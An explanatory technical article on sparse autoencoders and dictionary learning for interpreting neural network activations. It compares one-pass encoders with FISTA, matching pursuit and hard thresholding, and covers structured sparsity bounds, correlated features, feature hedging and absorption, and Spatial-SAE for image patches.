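The autoencoders' low scores partly reflect how the researchers trained them. With 100 features, the ReLU autoencoders and a variant called JumpReLU activated about 90 percent of the features on each input, although only 10 percent were truly active. The training penalty on activity was evidently too weak to produce sparse codes, so the plateau doesn't reliably measure what one pass can achieve.

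More data didn't fix the problem. With 100 features, the ReLU and TopK autoencoders stayed at about 0.35 to 0.45 as the training set grew to 100,000 samples, and JumpReLU fell below 0.1.

### Swapping the encoder

Barin-Pacela and colleagues then increased the number of features to 10,000 while keeping the number of active features fixed. When FISTA was given the true dictionary, the correlation between its inferred features and the true ones stayed at 0.95 or higher. FISTA runs a new search for each input and doesn't depend on the combinations of features in the training data, so it also worked on combinations the training data left out, where the lowest correlation was 0.83.

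Next the researchers kept each trained autoencoder's dictionary and replaced only the encoder with FISTA. In most cases this hardly helped, and the correlation stayed between about 0.15 and 0.4. They also trained a dictionary without an encoder, alternating between running FISTA and updating the dictionary to fit the resulting codes. This method, DL-FISTA, reached correlations of about 0.75 to 0.95 in the smaller problems. The researchers concluded that the dictionary is the main limit, because no inference method can recover the right features from a dictionary whose columns point in the wrong directions.

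DL-FISTA also failed in the largest problems, falling to about 0.3 with 10,000 features. With 5,000 features, the columns that either method learned had a cosine of only about 0.2 to 0.35 with the true directions. If the layer had about 124 dimensions, as the formula 2k ln(m/k) gives, the best match among 5,000 random directions would have a cosine of about 0.3. Both methods had therefore learned almost nothing about the true directions.

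A shortage of data may explain much of this failure. These experiments used 5,000 training samples with 10 active features in each, so with 5,000 features, each one was active in only about 10 samples. With 100 features, DL-FISTA improved from about 0.5 to 0.98 when the number of samples rose from 100 to 1,000 and each feature was active in about 100 samples instead of 10. The experiments therefore don't establish how well either method would learn a large dictionary from the much larger datasets available for language models.

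### Is the encoder or the dictionary to blame?

The TopK results complicate the conclusion because, with 100 features, the encoder appears to account for most of the loss. The columns of the TopK dictionary had an average cosine of 0.93 with the true directions. FISTA on this dictionary reached a correlation of about 0.87 on new combinations, and a few rounds of further dictionary learning raised it to 0.94. In the data experiment of the same size, the TopK encoder's codes reached a correlation of only 0.35 to 0.45, even on familiar combinations.

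Replacing the encoder also helped somewhat in other cases. With a stronger sparsity penalty in FISTA, the correlation for ReLU and JumpReLU dictionaries with 5,000 features rose from about 0.25 to 0.4. One appendix reports that replacing the encoder consistently improved on the original autoencoders, and another still describes the encoder as the bottleneck. The main text's conclusion holds best for the ReLU and JumpReLU models, whose dictionaries were poor.

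O'Neill and colleagues found the same pattern in their experiments. Per-input optimisation was the best method with the true dictionary but brought almost no benefit with the one the autoencoder learned, because a better inference method can't correct a wrong dictionary.

However, a bad encoder may be the reason the dictionary is wrong. An autoencoder adjusts its columns to rebuild y from the codes its encoder produces. If those codes contain the wrong features, training adjusts the wrong columns. DL-FISTA updates its dictionary from codes found by search, and with 100 features it learned much better columns than the ReLU and JumpReLU autoencoders. O'Neill and colleagues also found that sparse coding and encoders with a hidden layer learned dictionaries that scored about 10 percent higher than those of ordinary autoencoders. Replacing the encoder after training can't reveal this effect. The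 comparison with DL-FISTA isn't conclusive either, because its training procedure and sparsity penalty also differ from those of the autoencoders.

One-pass inference can also lose little, because a dictionary can adapt to a one-pass encoder. Liu, Issa and colleagues (2026), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition*, trained a dictionary and a TopK encoder together to rebuild known features. They then used the recovered features to predict the activations of a second system, which stored the same features along different directions. The prediction's R² stayed near 1 as long as d was above about k ln(m/k).

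Autoencoders trained only on the activations came close to this score. Liu and colleagues attribute the remaining difference to having to identify the features without seeing them. But their measure is more lenient than a one-to-one correlation with the true features. A linear prediction can still be accurate when each recovered feature mixes several true ones, because the regression can undo the mixing.

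The theorem still rules out exact recovery in this experiment, but the loss was small. Real networks learn their dictionaries, and later layers have to read the features. If training favours directions that are easy to read in one pass, tests with Gaussian dictionaries overestimate what an autoencoder loses.

### Extra layers and unfamiliar combinations

Adding a hidden layer to the encoder doesn't have the same effect as searching on each input. Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested this with three features in two dimensions, with two features active at a time. The training data included features 1 and 2 together and features 2 and 3 together, but never 1 and 3.

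An encoder with an extra layer of 256 units recovered the combinations it had seen in training almost perfectly. It failed completely on the new combination of features 1 and 3, because it had learned which combinations occurred in training and assigned those inputs to them. O'Neill and colleagues tested their hidden-layer encoders on data with the same distribution as the training data, so those encoders' better scores don't show that they would handle new combinations.

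### Tests on Pythia and Gemma

The true features of a language model are unknown, so Barin-Pacela and colleagues used an easier measure, the accuracy of simple classifiers trained on each method's codes. They used eight text datasets, with tasks such as recognising a news topic or the sentiment of a review. For comparison, they trained the same kind of classifier directly on the activations. The table shows the average accuracy in percent.

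| Input to the classifier | Pythia-70M, 2,048 learned features | Gemma 2 2B, 16,384 learned features |
|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 92.21 | 95.62 |
| Autoencoder codes | 92.21 | 94.63 |
| DL-FISTA codes | 92.38 | 95.79 |

On Gemma, DL-FISTA did better than the autoencoder on all eight datasets, by 0.31 to 2.24 percentage points, and better than the raw activations on six.

The advantage over raw activations is tiny, about 14 of the 8,000 test examples on Pythia. The Pythia methods also learned their features from only 50,000 tokens, compared with 406 million in the GPT-2 experiment. DL-FISTA changes both the dictionary and the decoder, so its advantage over the autoencoder doesn't show which change matters more.

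Barin-Pacela and colleagues state that the experiment shows only that the method is feasible at this scale and that the methods rank in the same order as in the controlled tests. The experiment can't test the failure on new combinations of concepts, because the training and test texts come from the same distribution and no public benchmark holds out known combinations in natural text.

### Autoencoders that search

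If poor codes lead to poor dictionaries, the search for codes should be part of training. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) introduced an autoencoder whose encoder runs matching pursuit.

This method sets each selected feature's value to the inner product of its column with the residual and never revises it. Suppose two features have the values 1 and 0.8 and their directions have an inner product of 0.5. The first step assigns 1 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 1.4 to the first feature, and the second step assigns 0.6 to the second. The method finds both features but gives each the wrong value. Orthogonal matching pursuit corrects the values by recalculating all of them after every selection.

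Vompa proposed an autoencoder based on iterative hard thresholding. A TopK encoder makes the first estimate. Each later pass corrects the estimate using the residual, as ISTA does, but with a learned step size, and then keeps only the k largest values. Unlike matching pursuit, this method can drop a feature it selected by mistake, and its number of passes doesn't depend on k.

Vompa trained both kinds of autoencoder on activations from the image model CLIP and the language model Qwen3-4B, with at most 32 active features. The added loss in the table is how much the original model's prediction error increases when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the activations.

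| Encoder | CLIP, R² of the reconstruction | CLIP, added loss | Qwen3-4B, added loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK, one pass | 0.700 | 0.056 | 0.100 |
| Hard thresholding, 4 more passes | 0.751 | 0.029 | 0.098 |
| Hard thresholding, 8 more passes | 0.758 | 0.023 | 0.125 |
| Hard thresholding, 16 more passes | 0.758 | 0.026 | 0.132 |
| Matching pursuit, 32 steps | 0.762 | 0.020 | 0.041 |

On CLIP, every form of iteration cut the added loss by nearly half or more. On Qwen3-4B, four extra passes of hard thresholding hardly changed the added loss, and eight or 16 increased it. Matching pursuit cut it by more than half. Vompa attributes this to a few features of the language model that have extremely large values. Matching pursuit removes these first, which makes the smaller features easier to find.

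On Qwen3-4B, R² was about 0.999 for every method, even though their added losses differed by a factor of three. An autoencoder can therefore explain nearly all the variance and still lose information that the model uses.

### The gap with a fixed dictionary

Mendoza-Smith measured the loss from one-pass inference more directly, by keeping trained dictionaries fixed and replacing their encoders with orthogonal matching pursuit. For the sparse dictionaries in that study, this reduced the reconstruction error by 15 to 25 percent. For the standard dictionary on Pythia-70M, the error fell from 34.3 to 27.0 percent of the activation vector's length. But even an optimised version of matching pursuit on a graphics processor was about 11,000 times slower than the encoder.

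One experiment helps separate errors in the values from errors in the choice of features. With seven nonzero entries per column, the encoder's error was 0.570. Selecting all 64 features at once and then calculating their best values reduced it to 0.546. Selecting them one at a time, recalculating the residual after each choice, reduced it to 0.458. About four fifths of the improvement came from the sequential search, which the single pass lacks.

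The benefit for the language model's predictions varied more. On Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-1B, the share of predictive performance that the reconstruction preserved rose by 0.014 to 0.118 for the sparse dictionaries, with the largest gains for those with the fewest nonzero entries. For dictionaries with 240 or 816 columns in 2,048 dimensions, it rose by just 0.003 to 0.007. These dictionaries have fewer features than dimensions, so the rank argument doesn't apply and a linear map can in principle remove all the interference.

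These figures measure how well the codes reconstruct y. Matching pursuit directly reduces reconstruction error, so its lower error is expected and doesn't prove that it selected the right features.

### Could a stronger encoder find features the network doesn't use?

According to O'Neill and colleagues, researchers chose simple encoders partly because they worried that more powerful ones might extract features the language model doesn't use. A neuron in the next layer also makes only one pass over the activations. If a property takes a long search to decode, the next layer may be unable to use it.

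O'Neill and colleagues consider this restriction too strict. They see no reason why one linear map should be enough to interpret a layer's activations, which result from many rounds of attention and feedforward computation. They also point out that the decoder can stay linear when the encoder is complex, so each feature still has a single direction, which researchers can use to change the model's behaviour.

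The objection is more serious for encoders with hidden layers than for per-input search. A large hidden layer can learn to compute a new property, such as whether two features are active together. The new property must help the linear decoder rebuild the activations, which limits this but doesn't prevent it. FISTA and matching pursuit have no learned weights apart from the dictionary, so they can't learn such a function. They can still assign activity to any dictionary columns that the network doesn't use.

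A feature can correspond to a clear property of the text even if the model never uses it, so the high interpretability scores on GPT-2 don't resolve the objection. To test whether the model uses the features that only the stronger encoder finds, researchers could remove their contributions from the activation vector and check whether the output changes as the explanations predict.

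## What changes when features occur together instead of independently?

Most of the results so far allow any k features to be active at once. In real inputs, some combinations are common and most never occur. For example, a text about Christmas is likely to mention December, and a picture of a poodle is always a picture of a dog. A decoder that uses these regularities needs fewer dimensions, but guarantees that rely on interference averaging out no longer hold when features occur together this way.

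### Fewer possible supports

The factor log(m/k) in the usual count comes from the number of possible supports. Baraniuk, Cevher and colleagues (2008), in *Model-Based Compressive Sensing*, work out what happens if only some supports can occur. They start from a theorem by Blumensath and Davies. Suppose N supports of size k are possible. A Gaussian matrix then changes the squared length of every allowed vector by at most a fraction δ, with probability at least 1 − e⁻ᵗ, if

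d ≥ (2/(cδ²)) × (ln(2N) + k ln(12/δ) + t)

where c is an unspecified constant. With fewer supports, the first term shrinks and the second stays the same.

Suppose the million features of the running example form 100,000 fixed blocks of ten, and the features in a block are always active together. When 100 features are active, they make up ten blocks. There are about 10⁴³ ways to choose ten blocks, compared with 10⁴⁴² ways to choose 100 features independently, so the natural logarithm of the number of supports falls from 1,018 to 100. For blocks of J features, the number of dimensions needed is on the order of k + (k/J) log(m/k). With blocks of ten, the second term is slightly smaller than the first.

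The requirement falls less than tenfold because the decoder still has to determine 100 values, which takes at least 100 dimensions even when the support is known. For a Gaussian dictionary, the cone calculation of Amelunxen and colleagues puts the recovery boundary at about 400 dimensions for a decoder that minimises the sum of the lengths of the blocks, compared with 1,310 for basis pursuit, which minimises the sum of absolute values. About 100 of the 400 dimensions are needed for the active values, 275 for the thresholds on the ten active blocks and the rest for suppressing inactive blocks. Basis pursuit needs more because it applies a threshold to each of the 100 active features separately.

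In a tree, a feature can be active only if its parent is. For example, "poodle" requires "dog", which requires "animal". Baraniuk and colleagues show that if every feature has at most two children, the number of possible supports has a limit that doesn't depend on m. For k = 100, the logarithm of the number of supports is at most 138. The number of dimensions needed therefore grows in proportion to k, regardless of how many features the tree contains.

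Their trees come from wavelets, which describe a signal at finer and finer scales. A hierarchy of concepts can branch much more. If each feature has b children, the logarithm is at most k(1 + ln b). For k = 100 and b = 1,000, this limit is about 790, so a broad hierarchy may save little.

In simulations with tree-structured signals of length 1,024, a decoder that used the tree structure recovered the signals nearly perfectly from about 3k measurements. CoSaMP, the standard iterative decoder it was based on, needed 5k. Doubling the signal length increased the number of measurements CoSaMP needed by about k but didn't change the number the tree-based decoder needed.

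### The decoder has to know the structure

All these savings come from the decoder, since the dictionary is still an ordinary Gaussian matrix. Where CoSaMP keeps the k largest entries of its estimate, the modified version keeps the best support the structure allows. For blocks, it keeps those with the largest norms, while trees require a special search. If A nearly preserves the norms of sums of up to four allowed vectors, each pass halves the error until it reaches about 15 times the noise. Ordinary basis pursuit doesn't use the block structure, so it still needs 1,310 dimensions on the same inputs.

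The assumed structure also has to match the data. Small deviations cause small errors, but when an input is far from the assumed structure, the decoder can at best return something close to the nearest signal that structure allows. For example, a decoder built for complete blocks would fill in a block's missing features and drop features that occur alone.

### Common and rare features

Uneven frequencies also reduce the effective number of supports, although they don't rule any out. If feature i is active independently with a small probability pᵢ, the logarithm of the number of typical supports is about

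sum of pᵢ(1 + ln(1/pᵢ)) over all features

The sum is 1,021 when pᵢ = 0.0001 for all million features. It falls to about 640 if 10,000 common features account for 90 of the 100 active ones on an average input and the other 990,000 account for ten.

A decoder benefits only if it treats common and rare features differently, which basis pursuit can do by penalising rare features more heavily. With the best weights, the cone calculation gives a boundary of about 730 dimensions instead of 1,310. The corresponding thresholds are about 2.0 standard deviations of the interference for common features and 3.8 for rare ones. An active common feature then uses about six dimensions and an active rare one about 17, so recovery may fail on an input with unusually many active rare features.

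### When interference adds up

The typical-case guarantees for one-pass readouts rely on interference terms having mixed signs, so that they partly cancel. If features that occur together also have similar directions, the terms have the same sign and add up.

Suppose an inactive feature has an inner product of 0.2 with each of the ten features in an active block, and all ten have the value 1. The inactive feature's readout is 2, twice the value of an active feature. If the inner products had random signs, the readout would typically be about 0.6 in magnitude, and if the features had random directions in 4,096 dimensions, about 0.05. Because the block is fixed, the error occurs every time the block is active. If supports were random, these ten features would almost never be active together, so a theorem about random supports could hold despite this error.

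Interference that adds up can also be useful. Suppose again that the features in a block always have the value 1 when active, and that the probe for each feature is the average of the block's ten directions. The ten features reinforce each other, while interference from other blocks still cancels. With random directions and a threshold at 1/2, about 1,100 dimensions are enough to identify the active features on 99 percent of inputs, compared with 13,100 when each probe is a single direction. This case is extreme, since ten features that always have the same value are in effect one feature, but trained networks use weaker correlations in a similar way.

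### Correlated features in toy models

Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks on two kinds of related features. In a correlated set, either all the features are active or none is, although their values vary independently. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature is active at a time.

How often two features occur together affects how well a model can represent them in opposite directions, because a ReLU decoder fails on such a pair only when both features are active. If each feature is active with probability p, both are active with probability p² when they are independent, p when they always occur together, and zero when they exclude each other.

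The networks tended to represent anticorrelated features in opposite directions. They represented correlated features in perpendicular directions if there was room. Otherwise, they used similar directions, so that the interference between the features was positive. With even less room, they stored only a combination of the correlated features, such as (x₁ + x₂)/√2, and lost the difference between them.

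In one experiment, a model stored three pairs of correlated features in two dimensions. When the features were sparse, their six directions formed a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. As the features became denser, the directions in each pair merged. Eventually the result was equivalent to principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps the directions along which the data vary most.

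A larger network with two sets of correlated features kept the directions within each set nearly perpendicular. Elhage and colleagues suggest that if real networks do the same, the features active on a particular kind of input may hardly interfere with each other, even though the layer as a whole uses superposition. By contrast, in the word vectors that Arora and colleagues tested, words that appear in the same document tended to have similar vectors.

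### Real word statistics

Prieto and colleagues trained the same kind of toy network on real text, using about 1.6 million passages from Wikipedia, each 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs long. Each of the 10,000 features indicates whether a particular common word occurs in a passage.

In a network with 1,000 dimensions, the directions for the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order when projected onto their two main components. The circle arises because January occurs in the text more often with December and February than with August. The directions for "Christmas" and "December" are similar, so "December" raises the readout for "Christmas". If a passage mentions all twelve months, their contributions to this readout almost cancel, so it doesn't falsely indicate "Christmas". A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, even though no two of their directions were perpendicular.

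PCA explains how this is possible. Suppose the feature values, measured from their averages, vary only within a space of d dimensions. PCA then loses nothing, and the interference on feature i is exactly

(1 − ‖aᵢ‖²)xᵢ

The feature's own direction supplies a fraction ‖aᵢ‖² of its value, and the correlated features supply the rest. This solution also needs smaller weights, because the squared lengths of the directions sum to d instead of about m. Weight decay, a common training penalty on large weights, therefore favours it. In the experiments, words formed clusters by meaning in a network with 200 dimensions. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but reappeared when the researchers added weight decay.

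When "Beatles" was the only active word, the network barely reconstructed it, with an R² near zero. In real passages, the R² was above 0.5, and in 81 percent of validation passages containing the word, the other words improved its reconstruction. A negative bias and the ReLU suppressed false positives in similar passages without it. The network partly infers the word from its context. This works on familiar text but could fail on new combinations of words, as it did for an autoencoder with an extra encoder layer.

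Word frequency made a large difference. In a network with 800 dimensions, a linear decoder recovered the 522 most frequent words with an R² of at least 0.5, which is a lenient standard. Another 4,073 words reached that level only with a nonlinear decoder, bringing the total to about 5.7 words per dimension.

Circles and other regular shapes can also arise when features don't occur together. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to give the relative positions of 1,000 American cities, such as whether one lies north-west of another. Each pair appeared only once in the data, so no cities were correlated. A linear probe could read the coordinates of cities it had not been trained on, with an R² of 0.98. The map-like arrangement arose because the task requires coordinates.

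### Hedging in narrow autoencoders

The usual sparsity rules for autoencoders don't depend on which features occur together, so activating "dog" counts the same whether or not "poodle" is active. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) studies the effect of this when the autoencoder has too few latents for all the features.

In their simplest test, Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with one latent on two features that had perpendicular directions in 50 dimensions. The first feature was active with probability 0.25. When the second was active independently with probability 0.2, the latent learned the first feature correctly. They then made the second feature a child of the first, active on 20 percent of the inputs where its parent was active and never otherwise. This time the latent mixed the two features, which they call hedging, and its cosine similarity to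 the child was about a quarter of its cosine similarity to the parent.

PCA predicts this mixture because, if we ignore the sparsity penalty, the best single direction for reconstructing the activations is the one along which they vary most. For the independent features, this is the first feature's direction. For the parent and child, it is the parent's direction plus 0.25 times the child's. The autoencoder combines the parent and child in the same way as the toy networks that stored one combination of two correlated features.

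When the second feature occurred only with the first, a stronger sparsity penalty didn't stop the first feature's latent from including some of the second, because including it doesn't make the latent active more often. When the second feature could also occur without the first, but less often than with it, a strong penalty did keep it out of the latent. When the second feature was less likely to occur if the first was present, the latent included a negative amount of it, whatever the penalty.

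Chanin and colleagues tested for hedging in language models by adding 64 latents to trained autoencoders and continuing training. If an old latent had contained part of a newly represented feature, its decoder column should lose that part. They measured how far the old columns moved within the space spanned by the new ones, then subtracted the figure for random columns. On Gemma 2 2B, the result was highest for autoencoders with up to about 4,096 latents. It fell as the autoencoders got larger but was still above zero at 65,536 latents.

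However, random columns are a lenient comparison, because activations vary more in some directions than in others, and both old and new columns may point towards the high-variance directions for reasons unrelated to hedging. In one example that does fit the hedging explanation well, a new latent responded to style sheets in web pages, and the old latent that lost the most in the new latent's direction responded to the HTML attribute that links such files.

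### Absorption in wide autoencoders

When the autoencoder has enough latents for both parent and child, a different problem appears, called absorption. An accurate code needs two active latents when both features are active. But if the child's decoder column is the sum of both directions, one latent gives the same reconstruction, and the parent's latent can stay off. For example, a latent for American cities may fail to respond to New York and Detroit, which have their own latents. Absorption gets worse as the autoencoder gets wider. The sparsity penalty causes it, whereas hedging comes from the reconstruction error.

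Matryoshka autoencoders reduce absorption by requiring the first few latents to reconstruct the activations on their own, then a larger group that includes them, and so on. The early groups therefore have to represent a parent feature without using a child's latent from a later group. But each small group is in effect a narrow autoencoder, so hedging increases.

Hedging adds some of the child's direction to the parent's encoder weights, and absorption subtracts some, so the errors can offset each other. Chanin and colleagues therefore gave the smaller groups less weight in training. In a toy example with one parent and three children, a weight of 0.25 made the errors nearly cancel. On Gemma 2 2B, they used five groups of 128 to 32,768 latents and set each group's weight to a constant fraction of the next larger group's. A fraction of about 0.75 gave better results than either a standard or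 an ordinary matryoshka autoencoder on several benchmarks, but another benchmark favoured higher fractions. A single fraction can't balance the errors for every feature, because the size of each error depends on how often parent and child occur together.

### Matching pursuit and hierarchies

*From Flat to Hierarchical* introduced its matching-pursuit autoencoder to handle hierarchies. The design assumes that features at different levels have perpendicular directions, but features at the same level may overlap. Suppose "poodle" and "beagle" have an inner product of 0.8, and both are perpendicular to "dog". For a picture of a poodle, a one-pass encoder using these directions as probes gives 1 for "dog", 1 for "poodle" and 0.8 for "beagle". A threshold high enough to exclude "beagle" would also exclude a weakly active "poodle".

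Matching pursuit selects "dog" and then "poodle", which leaves no signal to assign to "beagle". This works well because the picture contains only one breed. If both breeds were present, their overlap would again produce wrong values.

The researchers tested this on an artificial tree of features, varying the overlap within levels. They measured separately how well each autoencoder reproduced these overlaps and whether it introduced false ones between levels, and took the median of ten runs. Only the matching-pursuit autoencoder preserved both kinds of structure, while the standard and matryoshka autoencoders each failed to preserve at least one. The test matches the assumption behind the method, so it doesn't show how common such hierarchies are in trained networks. Matching pursuit also doesn't use the tree to restrict the possible supports, so it doesn't gain the reduction in dimensions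 that Baraniuk and colleagues proved for a decoder that does.

### Fragmented visual concepts

Image models divide a picture into a grid of patches. An object usually covers several neighbouring patches, so some of the structure in the features is known in advance. A standard autoencoder encodes each patch separately, so shuffling the patches doesn't change its training loss. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is one reason why autoencoders often split an object among several latents or leave holes in it.

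An alternative, Spatial-SAE, divides each patch's code into two parts. It predicts the first part from the neighbouring patches and uses the second to explain what remains. The training loss encourages neighbouring patches to have similar first parts and different second parts.

The researchers compared Spatial-SAE with standard autoencoders on artificial 16-by-16 grids with known features, in 300 matched runs for each of four encoder types. The table shows how often Spatial-SAE did better.

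| Encoder type | Correlation with true features | F1 for active features | R² of the reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| BatchTopK (TopK applied across a batch) | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| ReLU | 85.7% | 85.0% | 0% |
| JumpReLU | 98.7% | 100% | 100% |

With TopK and BatchTopK, the autoencoder that found the features better always reconstructed the activations less accurately, and the same was usually true with ReLU. For these three types, choosing autoencoders by reconstruction error would therefore usually have favoured the ones that were worse at finding the features. Adding the neighbour terms to an otherwise identical model raised F1 by up to 6.9 percentage points, so dividing the code into two parts doesn't explain the whole improvement.

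Mencattini and colleagues then used activations from the image model DINOv2 on photographs with labelled regions. For each labelled class, they found the latent that detected it best and expressed its F1 score as a percentage of a trained linear probe's score. With TopK, the average rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. A measure of how well the codes followed the regions' boundaries rose from 15.5 to 25.9.

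The second measure favours Spatial-SAE, because its training rewards similar codes in neighbouring patches. Its reconstruction R² was lower than the standard autoencoder's by 0.11 for patterns that change slowly across the image and by 0.37 for those that change from patch to patch, so it loses more of the fine detail. If DINOv2 uses features that occupy only one patch, the assumption that neighbouring patches are similar could make those features harder to find, even though it helps with large objects.
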